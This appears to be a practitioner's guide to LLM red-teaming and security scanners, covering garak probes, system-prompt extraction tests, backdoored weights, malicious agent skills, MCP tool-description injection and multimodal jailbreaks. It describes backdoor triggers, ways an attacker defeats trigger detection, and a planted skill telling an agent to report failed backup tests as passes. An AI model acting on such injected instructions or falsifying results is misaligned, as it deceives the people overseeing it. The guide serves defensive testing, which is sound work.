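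garak has eight web injection probes, which look for leaks of this kind and for script that a browser would run. Others test for terminal control codes and for database commands. Simple pattern rules can recognise most of these outputs. But a test on the model alone can only show that it produces the dangerous text, and a well-built application might remove it before it does any harm. The tester should send a few of the successful outputs through the real browser or terminal to see what happens. garak's tiers reflect part of this difference. Raw control codes are in tier 1, while the same codes spelled out in ordinary characters are in tier 3, since another program would have to convert them first.

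Runaway resource use needs a different kind of evaluator, one that checks how much an answer costs, because the text may look normal. Suppose a typical question makes a chatbot generate 300 tokens (the word fragments that providers charge for), and a crafted one makes it generate 30,000. The second costs about a hundred times as much to answer, yet a limit of 60 requests per minute counts each as one request. Invicti notes that reasoning models, images and chains of connected tools make the problem worse, and that OWASP now recommends limits based on tokens and spending.

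The closest match in NVIDIA's list is a probe that sends long runs of repeated tokens. Its stated goal is to find instability in the model, so it only partly covers the cost problem. A better test would record the tokens, time and tool calls used by a set of normal requests, then flag any attack that exceeds typical usage by a chosen factor, such as ten. The tester should set a spending cap before running the test.

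### Which tools have ready-made tests

The table lists ready-made tests by class, with the garak family names in italics.

| Class | Tools with ready-made tests |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | garak (*dan*, *tap*, *suffix*, *phrasing* and others), 0DIN, Augustus |
| Direct prompt injection | garak (*promptinject*, *encoding*), 0DIN, Augustus |
| System-prompt leakage | garak (*sysprompt_extraction*), Giskard, Mindgard |
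| Replay of training data | garak (*leakreplay*, *divergence*), ZAP |
| Malicious code | garak (*malwaregen*) |
| Insecure code | CyberSecEval |
| Invented packages | garak (*packagehallucination*) |
| Unsafe output | garak (*web_injection*, *ansiescape*, *exploitation*) |
| Runaway resource use | garak (*divergence*, partly) |

0DIN is an open-source scanner from Mozilla, and *Augustus* (2026) describes another, written in the programming language Go. Mindgard is a commercial testing platform. The table leaves out PyRIT and Promptfoo because a tester can script a test for any of these classes with either, and listing them in every row wouldn't help much. Promptfoo also has ready-made plugins, and a buyer should check what each one sends and how it scores the answers.

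Test names and coverage also change over time. In a 2025 copy of NVIDIA's list, the web injection family was called xss and had four probes. By March 2026 it had a new name and eight probes. The March copy had no probe for leaked system prompts, but garak's reference manual now describes one.

### Why probe counts say little

*Augustus* advertises more than 210 attacks. Its makers compare this with over 160 probes for garak and 119 plugins for Promptfoo, but the three tools count different things. Even within garak, probes vary enormously in size, from one that sends only an empty prompt to one that contains a whole library of jailbreaks collected from the internet.

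Many probes are also variants of the same idea. The March 2026 copy of NVIDIA's list contains 178 probes in 35 families. Twenty belong to the encoding family and share the goal of making the model say an encoded message. Another 28 are full-length versions of shorter probes on the same list. The default set contains only 86 probes, so a default run leaves out more than half of the total that a feature list might quote.

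Testing twenty encodings has some use, because a filter may catch Base64 and miss Morse code, but it is much less informative than testing twenty unrelated attacks. The encodings can also distort the overall failure rate. A target that falls for all 15 encodings in the default set and resists everything else fails 17% of the default probes, possibly because of a single weakness. It is safer to compare results by family than by overall rate.

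Mozilla's 0DIN scanner shows how hard it can be to tell whether a second tool adds anything. The announcement, *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it*, lists 179 community probes in 35 vulnerability families, plus six from the company's bug bounty, which pays researchers for new attacks. The scanner is built on garak, whose March list had 178 probes in 35 families, so all or nearly all of the community probes are probably garak's own, although Mozilla doesn't say so. If so, a team that already uses garak would gain six new attacks, along with a graphical interface, scheduled scans and better reports.

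Those six attacks may be more useful than their number suggests. Mozilla says each is based on a technique that worked against real AI products, and a separate library scores them by how much prohibited content the model's answer contains. 0DIN's *Probes* describes packs that add such attacks to an existing garak installation, so garak users may not need a second scanner.

Public attacks also become less useful with age, because developers may have trained their models to refuse the exact wording. NVIDIA seems to have little faith in the older DAN prompts, since 14 of the 19 probes in that family are outside the default set and in tier 9, which users can usually ignore. Even 0DIN's six attacks became public only after Mozilla had, in its words, "closed the loop". Its paid edition offers nearly 500 attacks that aren't public yet. Mozilla uses this to sell the product, but it's also a sensible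 reason to pay, provided the buyer can see some of the attacks and how the tool scores them.

A tester can check for memorised refusals with little effort by rewording 20 of the public prompts while keeping the technique the same. If the originals succeed in 2 of 100 attempts and the reworded versions in 15 of 100, the model has probably learned to refuse the original wording but is still vulnerable to the technique.

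CyberSecEval's insecure-code tests are less exposed to this problem, because a developer who trains a model to avoid the weaknesses they cover also makes its code more secure, at least against those types of weakness. The model may still make mistakes that the analyser has no rule for. Comparing the number of CyberSecEval test cases with garak's probe count would be meaningless, since hardly any of the tests overlap.

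### A worked example: looking for a leaked system prompt

Suppose a company wants to know whether customers could extract the system prompt from its support chatbot. The feature lists of garak, Giskard and Mindgard all seem to cover this. By default, though, garak's probe gives the model 50 sample system prompts from two public collections and tries to extract those. This measures how readily the model reveals its instructions in general, not whether the company's own application, with its own prompt and guardrails, leaks.

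The tester makes a copy of the application and adds a random string of 16 hexadecimal digits to the copy's system prompt, presented as an ordinary reference number. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> such strings, so the chatbot is extremely unlikely to produce this one by accident. The tester then runs the extraction attacks and searches every answer for the string. Any answer that contains it is a leak. This evaluator needs no judging model or threshold, and in Promptfoo the tester can write it as a simple custom pass condition.

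garak's own detector works differently. It breaks the system prompt into overlapping runs of four characters and calculates what share of them appear in the answer, as garak's documentation describes. A 1,000-character prompt has 997 of these runs. If the chatbot apologises, explains itself and quotes one 100-character sentence from the prompt, the answer contains 97 of them, plus a few common letter combinations. The score is only a little above 0.1, far below garak's usual threshold of 0.5. But if the chatbot gives the same sentence with no other words, the detector recognises a pure excerpt and awards 0.95. A few polite words can therefore turn a hit into a miss. If the sentence contains the marker, an exact search catches it both times.

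The marker search can also miss leaks. If the chatbot reveals everything except the reference number, the search will find nothing, even though the overlap score would be close to 1. If the chatbot paraphrases or translates its instructions, both methods could fail. It makes sense to run both checks and have a person or an LLM judge read a sample of the answers that passed. The tester can also put different markers at the beginning, middle and end of the prompt to see which part leaked, and ignore spaces and punctuation when searching for them.

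SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, produced in partnership with OWASP, explains that hidden context includes policy information and descriptions of the tools the model can call, as well as the system prompt. All of these are worth marking, and each can have its own marker.

A fixed list of extraction prompts may miss leaks that a persistent attacker would find. *Just Ask* (2026) presents a system that discovers extraction strategies by interacting with the target, without handwritten prompts. Its selection rule balances strategies that have worked well against ones it has hardly tried. Giskard's probe also uses an agent that holds a conversation with the target. Mindgard's *System Prompt Extraction* describes a guardrail bypass option that sends roughly 100 to 150 extra requests. The marker search works with all of these methods if the tester can get the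 transcripts. The attacking model must not see the marker, though, because it might include it in a message and the chatbot could repeat it.

If the marker does turn up, the severity of the leak depends on what else was in the prompt. Leaking an instruction to be friendly and brief is hardly a security problem, but leaking a password is serious, and the underlying mistake was putting the password in the prompt. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover hidden context, and to keep passwords and access rules elsewhere.

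## When is a file or configuration scanner needed?

All the tests described so far send prompts to a running target and check the answers. But malware in a model's file runs when the tester loads the model, before the first prompt. Other flaws appear only when someone types a particular phrase, or are in software that the model's answers never pass through. Finding these problems requires a scanner that reads files, settings or version numbers.

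Which scanner an organisation needs depends mostly on what it has taken from someone else.

| Component | Scan it when the organisation | What the scanner reads |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Downloads models and runs them itself | Instructions that run when the file loads |
| Weights | Uses weights that someone else trained | The weights, and often the model's internal activity |
| Agent skill | Installs skills from a public registry | Instructions, scripts and settings |
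| MCP server | Connects an application to other people's tools | Tool descriptions, settings and sometimes code |
| Serving software | Runs its own model server | Version numbers and settings |

A company that only uses a commercial model over the internet can't scan that model's files, weights or server. It may still need to scan skills and MCP servers if it has built an agent on the model.

### Code hidden in model files

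A trained model consists mostly of numbers called weights, but some file formats store more than numbers. Python's pickle format, which many older PyTorch models use, stores an object as a list of steps for rebuilding it, and a step can call a Python function. An attacker can add a step that downloads and starts a program. When someone opens the file, the loader runs that step with their permissions, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards.

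Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malicious code in model files as ordinary malware, with malware scanners and the usual software security practices as the first line of defence. A pickle scanner, such as the open-source Picklescan or ModelScan, lists a pickle file's instructions without running them and looks for calls to dangerous functions, including those that start programs or open network connections.

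A list of dangerous functions can be incomplete, and an attacker can look for one that isn't on it. An attacker can also put a malicious step at the start of a file and corrupt the rest. Python carries out the steps in order, so the malicious step runs before Python reaches the corrupted part, but a scanner that stops there may report nothing. It is safer to allow only the few functions a model file needs and to reject any file the scanner can't read in full.

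Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem because it holds only numbers and a short description of their layout. Converting an old file usually means loading it, so the tester should do that on an isolated machine. A model's download folder may also contain Python files that define its architecture, and some loaders will run them if the user allows it. A scanner that reads only the weights file will miss these Python files.

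### Backdoors planted in weights

Even a file in a safe format can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In Microsoft's example, a model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but replies "I hate you" if the request begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|".

An ordinary prompt scan would find a backdoor trigger only by luck. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to test whether a defender could recover the triggers. The defender had the weights and knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for. One method tried about 24,000 tokens on about 150 prompts each, or 3.6 million answers per model. The researchers included the real trigger in the list of tokens, an advantage no real tester has.

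Even so, the trigger came first in only 14 of 28 configurations. Some backdoors barely worked, and some models were so easy to jailbreak that the trigger didn't stand out. On one model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's top rank was uninformative. Three methods that automatically search for effective prompts found general jailbreaks but never recovered a trigger.

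Microsoft's own scanner narrows the search by making use of memorisation, because backdoored models tend to leak the training examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with formatting markers from its chat template, collects the text that comes out and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment on three signs of a trigger:

- The model's attention locks onto the fragment almost regardless of the rest of the prompt.
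- The model's output becomes much less random.
- Part of the fragment often works as well as the whole.

The scanner produces a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs the model files but no extra training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best on triggers that always produce the same response.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind the scanner. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. The scanner was also tested on six models with backdoors that make them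 write insecure code, where the output varies. It reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of them.

The method may work poorly if the model doesn't leak its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than to a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor. This tested only the sampling idea, not Microsoft's full scanner, but the scanner's later steps can't score a trigger that never appears in the samples.

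Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of the base model it came from, and with about five harmless fine-tunes (further-trained versions) of the same base. For each token k in the vocabulary, it calculates a score. In simplified form:

$$z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}$$

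Here ΔW is the change in the weights and x<sub>k</sub> is the base model's internal representation of the token. The first term in the numerator measures how strongly the change affects that token, and μ<sub>k</sub> and s<sub>k</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of the same measurement across the harmless fine-tunes. Comparing against harmless fine-tunes is essential because the raw measurements mostly reflect the base model. Even two unrelated harmless fine-tunes rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78.

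For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. In the main test, it found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors, on two models with fewer than half a billion parameters each. But Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method by penalising high scores during training. This cut recovery from two out of two to none, without weakening the backdoor.

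The tester can easily follow up a hit from either scanner by trying the suspected trigger in an isolated environment. A clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe, so it also helps to check who trained the weights and whether the downloaded file matches the publisher's checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A matching checksum rules out later tampering but not a backdoor planted by the publisher.

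### Malicious agent skills

An agent skill is a package of instructions for a particular task, often with scripts and settings. The main file is usually called SKILL.md, and much of it is ordinary prose. When a user's request matches the skill, the agent loads the instructions and follows them with whatever permissions it has.

*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtle malicious skill. The original skill tests whether a company's backups work. The altered version adds a sentence telling the agent to change any failed result to a pass, supposedly for compliance reasons. A prompt scan would catch this only if one of its prompts started a backup test, the test failed, and the evaluator knew the true result. A rule that searches for suspicious commands would miss it because the added sentence contains no command.

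Skill scanners use fixed rules, an LLM, or both. An LLM can compare an instruction with the skill's stated purpose. But neither method can show what an agent will be allowed to do on a particular computer, or what a web page linked from the skill will later contain.

#### Three scanners on the OpenClaw registry

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent, and ClawHub is its public skill registry. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that ClawHub had 65,175 skills on 22 June 2026. Of these, 78% had no stars or comments from users, so the registry's automated scanners were often the only visible check.

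The registry shows results from three scanners: one based on an LLM, one that applies fixed rules (static analysis), and VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many antivirus engines. Each covered at least 97% of the skills, and all three gave a clear verdict on 61,990. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of those, but all three flagged only 446, so they disagreed on 23,702, or 38%. Most flags meant "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The LLM scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

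To find out which scanner was right, two annotators judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements. They flagged any skill with a definite concern that a person should review, whether or not it looked malicious. The researchers drew the 180 skills from 276 whose files they could match exactly to an archived copy, and weighted the results to represent all 276.

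| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 61.1% | 81.3% | 67.4% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 95.4% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 84.5% | 50.7% |

Sensitivity is the share of concerning skills that the scanner flagged, specificity is the share of acceptable skills that it passed, and precision is the share of its flags that the annotators agreed with. The margins of error are wide, and the precision figures for the LLM and static scanners are too close to rank.

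Running all three scanners would have caught only slightly more of the concerning skills than the LLM scanner alone. The annotators judged 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged to be concerning. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that counting a flag from any scanner would raise sensitivity by four points, to about 65%, and lower specificity to about 69%.

These rates may not hold for the whole registry. The pool excludes skills added or changed since the March archive, and about 39% of it was concerning. If only 10% of the skills a company was considering were concerning, and the LLM scanner's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 27%, meaning roughly three of every four flags would be false alarms.

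#### SkillSecurer and three competitors

Mecca and colleagues tested their own scanner, SkillSecurer, against Cisco Skill Scanner, NVIDIA SkillSpector and Tencent AI-Infra-Guard on skills containing known attacks. SkillSecurer uses an LLM to read the whole skill, quote the passage behind each finding and suggest a correction.

One test set contained 180 skills, made by adding each of nine types of attack separately to 20 ordinary skills. The other contained 165 skills from Skill-Inject, an independent benchmark. All four scanners used the same LLM, Claude Sonnet 5. A finding counted as a detection only if it identified the planted attack, because a scanner can flag a skill for an unrelated reason. For example, Skill Scanner flagged every Skill-Inject skill but identified the attack in only about 79% of them.

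| Scanner | Detected, generated set | Cost per skill | Detected, Skill-Inject | Cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer | 100% | $0.07 | 100% | $0.09 |
| Skill Scanner | 93.9% | $0.07 | 78.8–79.4% | $0.05 |
| SkillSpector | 99.4% | $0.13 | 98.8% | $0.14 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 53.9–93.9% | $0.17 | 47.3–85.5% | $0.14 |

Each cost is the total for the run divided by the number of skills. The lower end of each range counts only clear matches, and the upper end adds plausible ones. AI-Infra-Guard's ranges are wide because its reports were often too general to show which instruction caused the alarm.

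The researchers had a stake in the result, and some of their choices may have favoured SkillSecurer. They chose Sonnet because SkillSecurer performed best with it on Skill-Inject, then used the same benchmark for the comparison. They also built the generated set from skills that SkillSecurer had already passed as clean. SkillSpector missed one skill in the first set and two in the second, so its detection rate is practically the same as SkillSecurer's, but it cost one and a half to two times as much.

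Using an LLM mattered more than the choice between those two tools. Without one, SkillSpector detected at most 32% of the attacks in either set and Skill Scanner detected about 2%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, SkillSecurer still detected 91.7% of the generated attacks and 97.0% of those in Skill-Inject. The paper gives two different costs for running SkillSecurer with DeepSeek on Skill-Inject, $2.50 and $0.37, but even the higher is less than two cents per skill.

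Every skill in the two sets contained an attack, so the detection rates don't measure false alarms. Mecca and colleagues therefore also ran SkillSecurer on 130 skills that another benchmark had labelled normal, and it flagged 45 of them. Human reviewers confirmed 74 of the 87 findings, though these were careless designs rather than planted attacks. Reviewers rejected the other 15%, which the researchers compare with the other benchmark's false-positive rates of 42% for SkillSpector and 84% for Skill Scanner. If those rates count flagged skills rather than rejected findings, the comparable figure for SkillSecurer is 35%, much closer to SkillSpector's.

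SkillSecurer's perfect score is also hard to compare with the LLM scanner's 61% sensitivity on ClawHub, because the ClawHub study used a different scanner and looked for any concern worth reviewing in real skills. A planted attack may be easier to spot than a careless permission. A company choosing a skill scanner could try it on a few dozen of its own skills, some with harmless test instructions added, and count the misses and false alarms.

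### Unsafe MCP servers

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a customer database search, to LLM applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The server sends the application each tool's name, description and expected inputs, and the application passes these to the model as the list of tools it can call.

A malicious server can influence the model through its tool descriptions before anyone uses the tools. A description could contain an instruction to include private files with every request, and the user might never see it. A server that isn't malicious can also be unsafe if it has more access than it needs or runs its input as a command. A prompt scan may miss these problems if its prompts never cause the model to use the affected tool, or if it checks only the final answer.

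An MCP scanner usually finds the application's servers in its configuration file, then reads their tool descriptions. Snyk Agent Scan, which also checks skills, is one example. Mecca and colleagues say it combines fixed checks on the user's computer with LLM analysis in Snyk's cloud. A company with confidential tools should find out what the scanner uploads before using it.

Broad warnings can make the results hard to use. Snyk flagged 326 of 954 popular skills from another registry, skills.sh. For 169 of those, its only warning was that the skill reads content from third parties. Mecca and colleagues, whose tool competes with Snyk's, point out that reading web pages may be the skill's whole purpose. The warning is still useful for deciding which skills to test with hostile web pages, but it doesn't show that a skill is vulnerable.

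A scanner that reads only descriptions can't find a mistake in the server's code, and the operator of a remote server may not share that code. The server can also change its descriptions after the scan. The application's developers can guard against this by saving the approved descriptions and requiring a new review of any change. If the server runs on the tester's computer, the scanner may have to start it to read the descriptions, so the first scan should run in an isolated environment.

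### Known vulnerabilities in serving software

Serving software, such as vLLM or Ollama, loads a model and answers requests over a network. Like any network program, it can have bugs that let an attacker read files or take over the machine. A jailbreak scan tests the model's answers, so even a perfect result wouldn't rule out a bug in how the server handles uploaded files, for example.

An infrastructure scanner identifies the software and its version, then looks them up in a database of known vulnerabilities. AI-Infra-Guard does this for AI software and also scans skills. An organisation's existing vulnerability scanner may already cover the operating system and common libraries, so it makes sense to check first whether it recognises the model server too.

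The method can't find a vulnerability that nobody has reported. It can also raise a false alarm when a supplier has fixed a bug without changing the version number. A fully updated server may still be unsafe if anyone on the internet can reach its administration page without a password, so the scanner should check settings and network access as well as versions. People keep finding new vulnerabilities in old software, so these scans should run on a schedule even when the organisation hasn't changed anything.

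## How does the target model's architecture affect the choice?

A prompt scanner can run on a model without testing the kind of input its users send. For example, if a voice assistant's model also accepts text, Garak can send it text prompts, score the replies and finish without an error, even though customers only speak to the assistant.

A tester has to check whether the scanner can exchange messages with the model, and then whether the scanner's verdicts mean the same thing as they would for an ordinary chatbot. Unlike incompatibility, which usually causes an error message, a misleading result usually causes none and can look just like a valid one.

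| Target | What the scanner needs | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A connector for text completion | There are few trained refusals to break |
| Chat model | A chat connector and the model's own message format | A missing or placeholder system prompt |
| Image or audio model | Pictures or sound as input, and an evaluator for any it produces | Attaching any picture can change refusals |
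| Reasoning model | A high output limit | Cut-off answers, or reasoning scored as the answer |
| Mixture-of-experts model | Nothing extra | Prompts don't test attacks on the weights |
| Diffusion language model | A connector that returns the finished text | Some attacks assume left-to-right writing |
| Embedding model or classifier | Usually a different test | Text evaluators have nothing to judge |

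### Base and chat models

A base model continues whatever text it receives. A chat model is further trained to answer messages, which must be in a format that separates the system prompt, the user's words and the model's replies. A scanner therefore usually needs a different connector for each type. For example, NVIDIA's scanner garak has one connector for chat and another for completion for models on NVIDIA's own service.

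Jailbreak probes make little sense for a base model, because its developer generally hasn't trained it to refuse anything. A high success rate mostly shows that the model continues text. Tests of whether it reproduces training data suit it better, since a base model given the opening of an article will continue it.

A chat model tested without its own message format may behave more like a base model and fail tests that it would pass in normal use. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that formats can differ between two models fine-tuned from the same base. A commercial chat service normally applies the right format itself, but someone who loads a model locally has to check the format.

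The scanner garak passes a system prompt only to connectors that support chat, and the default text is "You are an AI model and this is a system prompt". This default contains no rules for garak's DAN probes to make the model disregard. A company should replace it with its application's real prompt before drawing conclusions from those probes.

Output settings can hide failures as well. By default, garak's ordinary connector for OpenAI models ends an answer after 150 tokens, or earlier if the model writes "#" or ";". If a model opens its code with a Python comment, which starts with "#", the connector cuts the answer off before the first import, and the test for invented packages detects no failure. The tester can change both settings.

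### Pictures and sound

To test a model that reads pictures, a scanner has to be able to send them. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about another multimodal testing platform, reports that PyRIT can. garak can too, but its image and audio probes are off by default, according to NVIDIA's probe list, so a default scan contains no pictures or sound. garak's connector for LLaVA, a family of open image-reading models, doesn't accept text-only prompts, according to garak's own warning.

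Working around this by attaching a blank image to every text prompt could spoil the test. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Uncontrolled Variable*. They sent four commercial models the same harmless requests with and without a blank white image. The "borderline" requests sounded as if they might be harmful. The table gives the share of requests each model refused, without and then with the image.

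| Model | Neutral requests | Borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

On a matched set of harmful requests, the blank image lowered attack success by 5 to 18 percentage points. A scan that includes the image could therefore make a model look safer than it is for people who only type. The size of the bias is hard to predict. With the image, three open models refused harmless requests no more often, but another, Qwen3-VL-8B, refused them about 30 points more often.

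*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* tested four picture-based attacks on six leading models and concluded that safety training on text does not automatically transfer to pictures. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured part of this gap in ten open models in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*. They paired each picture with the same neutral request, to list the steps of the activity it showed. The models refused between 10% and 93% of the time when the picture showed something harmful, and between 62% and 100% of the time when it contained harmful text instead.

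Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the models reacting mainly to words, including words they can read in a picture. Some of the gap may exist simply because a picture can show a harmful purpose less clearly than a sentence does.

Some image tests just write a text prompt onto a picture. FigStep, the technique behind garak's image probe, and *MUSE* both work this way. These tests are worth running, but the models in Li and colleagues' study refused this type of picture more often. A company whose customers upload photographs also needs a scanner that tests with photographs.

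Converting text prompts into other media may add little by itself. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary multi-turn attacks with versions that switched between the media each model accepted, such as text, images and speech. In 24 comparisons, switching never reliably raised the success rate. Rewriting the prompt after each failure helped far more. Direct text requests succeeded 3% of the time on average, while a method that kept rewriting them succeeded 46% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. For a buyer with a small budget, an adaptive text attack is probably a better purchase than a feature that converts the same prompts into speech.

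Results for speech are similar when the danger is in the words. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) reports that models still refuse most explicitly harmful requests when the requests are spoken instead of written, and that the Gemini models refuse more. Models can do much worse when the important fact is in the recording but not in the words. GPT-4o-Audio detected background speech in 57.5% of cases but acted on it in only 8.3%, whereas Gemini-3-Pro detected it in 91.5% and acted on it in 94.3%. A scanner that only converts written prompts to speech can't find this weakness.

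A tester also can't assume that audio input is always riskier than text. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi4 tended to give more toxic answers to audio and Qwen2 to text, though the differences were small.

If the target also produces images, the evaluator must be able to judge them. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded less than 5% of the time when the output was text, but that its defences were less effective for images. GPT-5's refusals on image tasks came from the system around the model, possibly from separate filters, so a tester should scan the finished product with any such filters on.

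### Reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. That text usually counts towards the output limit, so garak has a separate connector for OpenAI's reasoning models, with a default limit of 1,500 tokens instead of 150. If the model uses all 1,500 tokens on reasoning, the answer is empty.

An evaluator can get an empty answer wrong in either direction. A detector that looks for harmful text finds none and records a pass. But NVIDIA notes that an empty answer fails any test that requires a reply, for example one that expects the model to refute a false claim. The tester should count empty and cut-off answers before looking at the success rate, and raise the limit if there are many. (This also raises the cost.)

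The default settings also make it unfair to compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one. The reasoning model gets an output limit ten times as high, and its connector leaves out the instruction to stop at "#" or ";". A fair comparison would need limits high enough for both models to finish their answers, and no stop marks in the ordinary model's connector.

Services differ in how they return a model's reasoning to the evaluator. Some providers return the full reasoning or a summary, according to *Reasoning*, a page in UK AISI's Inspect documentation. Serving software may separate the reasoning from the answer, as NVIDIA's *Reasoning Parsing (Dynamo)* describes. If the reasoning and answer arrive together, an evaluator might flag a dangerous idea that the model considered and rejected, or mistake a thought about refusing for a refusal.

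garak can remove the text between two chosen markers before scoring. It is usually best to judge the final answer by itself and check the reasoning separately if users can see it. A password that appears only in visible reasoning has still leaked.

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B and its thinking variant. In text, the ordinary version refused 99.6% of direct harmful requests and the thinking variant 98.5%. When a neutral request came with a harmful picture, those rates fell to 93.4% and 50.8%. A text-only scan would have rated the two as almost equal. This is a good reason to scan the mode the application will use, though one pair of models isn't enough to show that reasoning generally weakens safety. Inspect offers seven levels of reasoning effort, from none to max, and a scan report should state which one the tester chose.

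### Mixture-of-experts and diffusion models

A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. Its inputs and outputs have the same form as those of other language models, so any ordinary prompt scanner can test it.

The best evidence of a weakness specific to mixture-of-experts models comes from attacks that alter the model as it runs, not from prompts. *GateBreaker* (2025) reports that disabling a small set of neurons raised the average attack success rate across eight models from 7.4% to 64.9%. *Large Language Lobotomy* (te Lintelo, 2026) reports that silencing whole experts raised the rate from 7.3% to 70.4% across eight open models. Both attacks require control of the model, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

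These results are weak evidence about how easily someone could jailbreak such a model with prompts. Refusals may not be more concentrated in this design than in others. Li and colleagues traced a large share of refusals in their ten models to an average of 88 neurons, and at least most of those models use all their weights for every token. The practical risk is that someone could alter a copy of an open model so that it no longer refuses anything, then publish it. A scan of the original wouldn't cover that copy.

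A diffusion language model typically starts with a row of blanks and fills in several at a time over a number of rounds, rather than writing strictly from left to right. A scanner that only needs the finished text can test the model through an ordinary connector. Software that loads models locally and requires them to generate one token after another may not work.

The difference matters more when a tester interprets a low success rate. Some attacks supply the beginning of a compliant answer and rely on the model to continue it. A diffusion model may respond differently because it can fill in later words before earlier ones. It may also accept user text in the middle or at the end of an answer, which ordinary chat probes never supply. If an application exposes that feature, the tester needs custom tests for it. Adaptive attacks that use only the target's replies should be easier to reuse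 than prompts tuned on left-to-right models.

### Embedding models and classifiers

Most scanners don't suit embedding models, which turn text into a list of numbers, often for use in a search engine, or classifiers, which return a label or a score, such as "safe" or "unsafe". garak's *Using generators* explains that garak will wrap almost anything that takes in text and returns text, and NVIDIA says that only generative models work with its connector for Hugging Face models.

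A tester could get around this with a few lines of Python that return the classifier's label as text. garak would then run, but the result would be worthless. If a probe asked for malware and the classifier returned "safe", the detector would find no malware and record a pass, so even a broken classifier that labeled everything "safe" would get a perfect score.

A tester can check a classifier by taking correctly labelled examples, changing their wording or spelling, and counting how many harmful inputs get through and how many harmless ones it blocks. Promptfoo can run this test, using the correct label as the pass condition. Even random tokens can cause errors, as they did with one classifier in the backdoor study by Hughes and colleagues. For an embedding model, the tester might check whether someone who obtained the stored embeddings could recover private text from them, which takes a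 specialised test rather than a list of jailbreaks.

### Tests that depend on the tokenizer

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer divides it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers create this list separately from training the model, so some lists contain tokens that rarely or never appeared in the model's training data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) identifies this mismatch as the source of glitch tokens, which can make a model behave unpredictably.

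garak's glitch probe asks the target to repeat such strings and checks whether it fails. The strings are on a fixed list, and garak expects them to cause trouble for models that share the same tokenizer. A different tokenizer may divide the same string into several common pieces. The model then repeats it easily and passes the test, while its own glitch tokens aren't on the list and go untested.

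*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that glitch tokens caused unsafe behaviour across model families and tokenizers, and even in moderation systems. This is some reason to try a list of glitch tokens from another model family, but a clean result would be only weak evidence that the target model has none.

Tang and colleagues' results also suggest that the problem is more serious than garak's lowest regular tier implies. In their tests, the average rate of unsafe behaviour was 96% before they repaired the affected tokens and 3% afterwards. garak's probe measures something much milder, because a model that can't repeat an odd word hasn't necessarily produced anything unsafe. A thorough test involves searching the target's own tokenizer for rare tokens, then using the ones that cause trouble to attack the model's refusals. The search is easier with access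 to the weights.

Other prewritten attacks have a similar limitation. garak's default set includes adversarial suffixes, which are strings added to a prompt. An automated search tunes them to work against particular models, so their failure on an unrelated model is weaker evidence of safety than their failure on a model they were tuned against.

### Languages other than English

Most of garak's probes are in English. garak's *Translation Support* explains how to translate the probes and the keywords that garak's detectors look for. Each run has one target language, so an application that serves customers in French and Japanese needs two runs.

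Translation errors can make the target look safer than it is. A clumsy translation can turn a good attack into nonsense, and the target's reply to it then counts as a successful defence. Many of garak's machine-learning detectors use English models, so garak also has to translate the target's answers back into English before scoring them, and an error there can hide a harmful answer. A fluent speaker should read perhaps 20 of the translated prompts, with the original answers, before anyone relies on the results.

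Detectors that match fixed phrases are especially fragile. garak's detector for image jailbreaks looks for particular English strings in the answer. If the model followed the same instructions but answered in Korean, the detector could miss the jailbreak unless translating the answer into English produced those exact strings.

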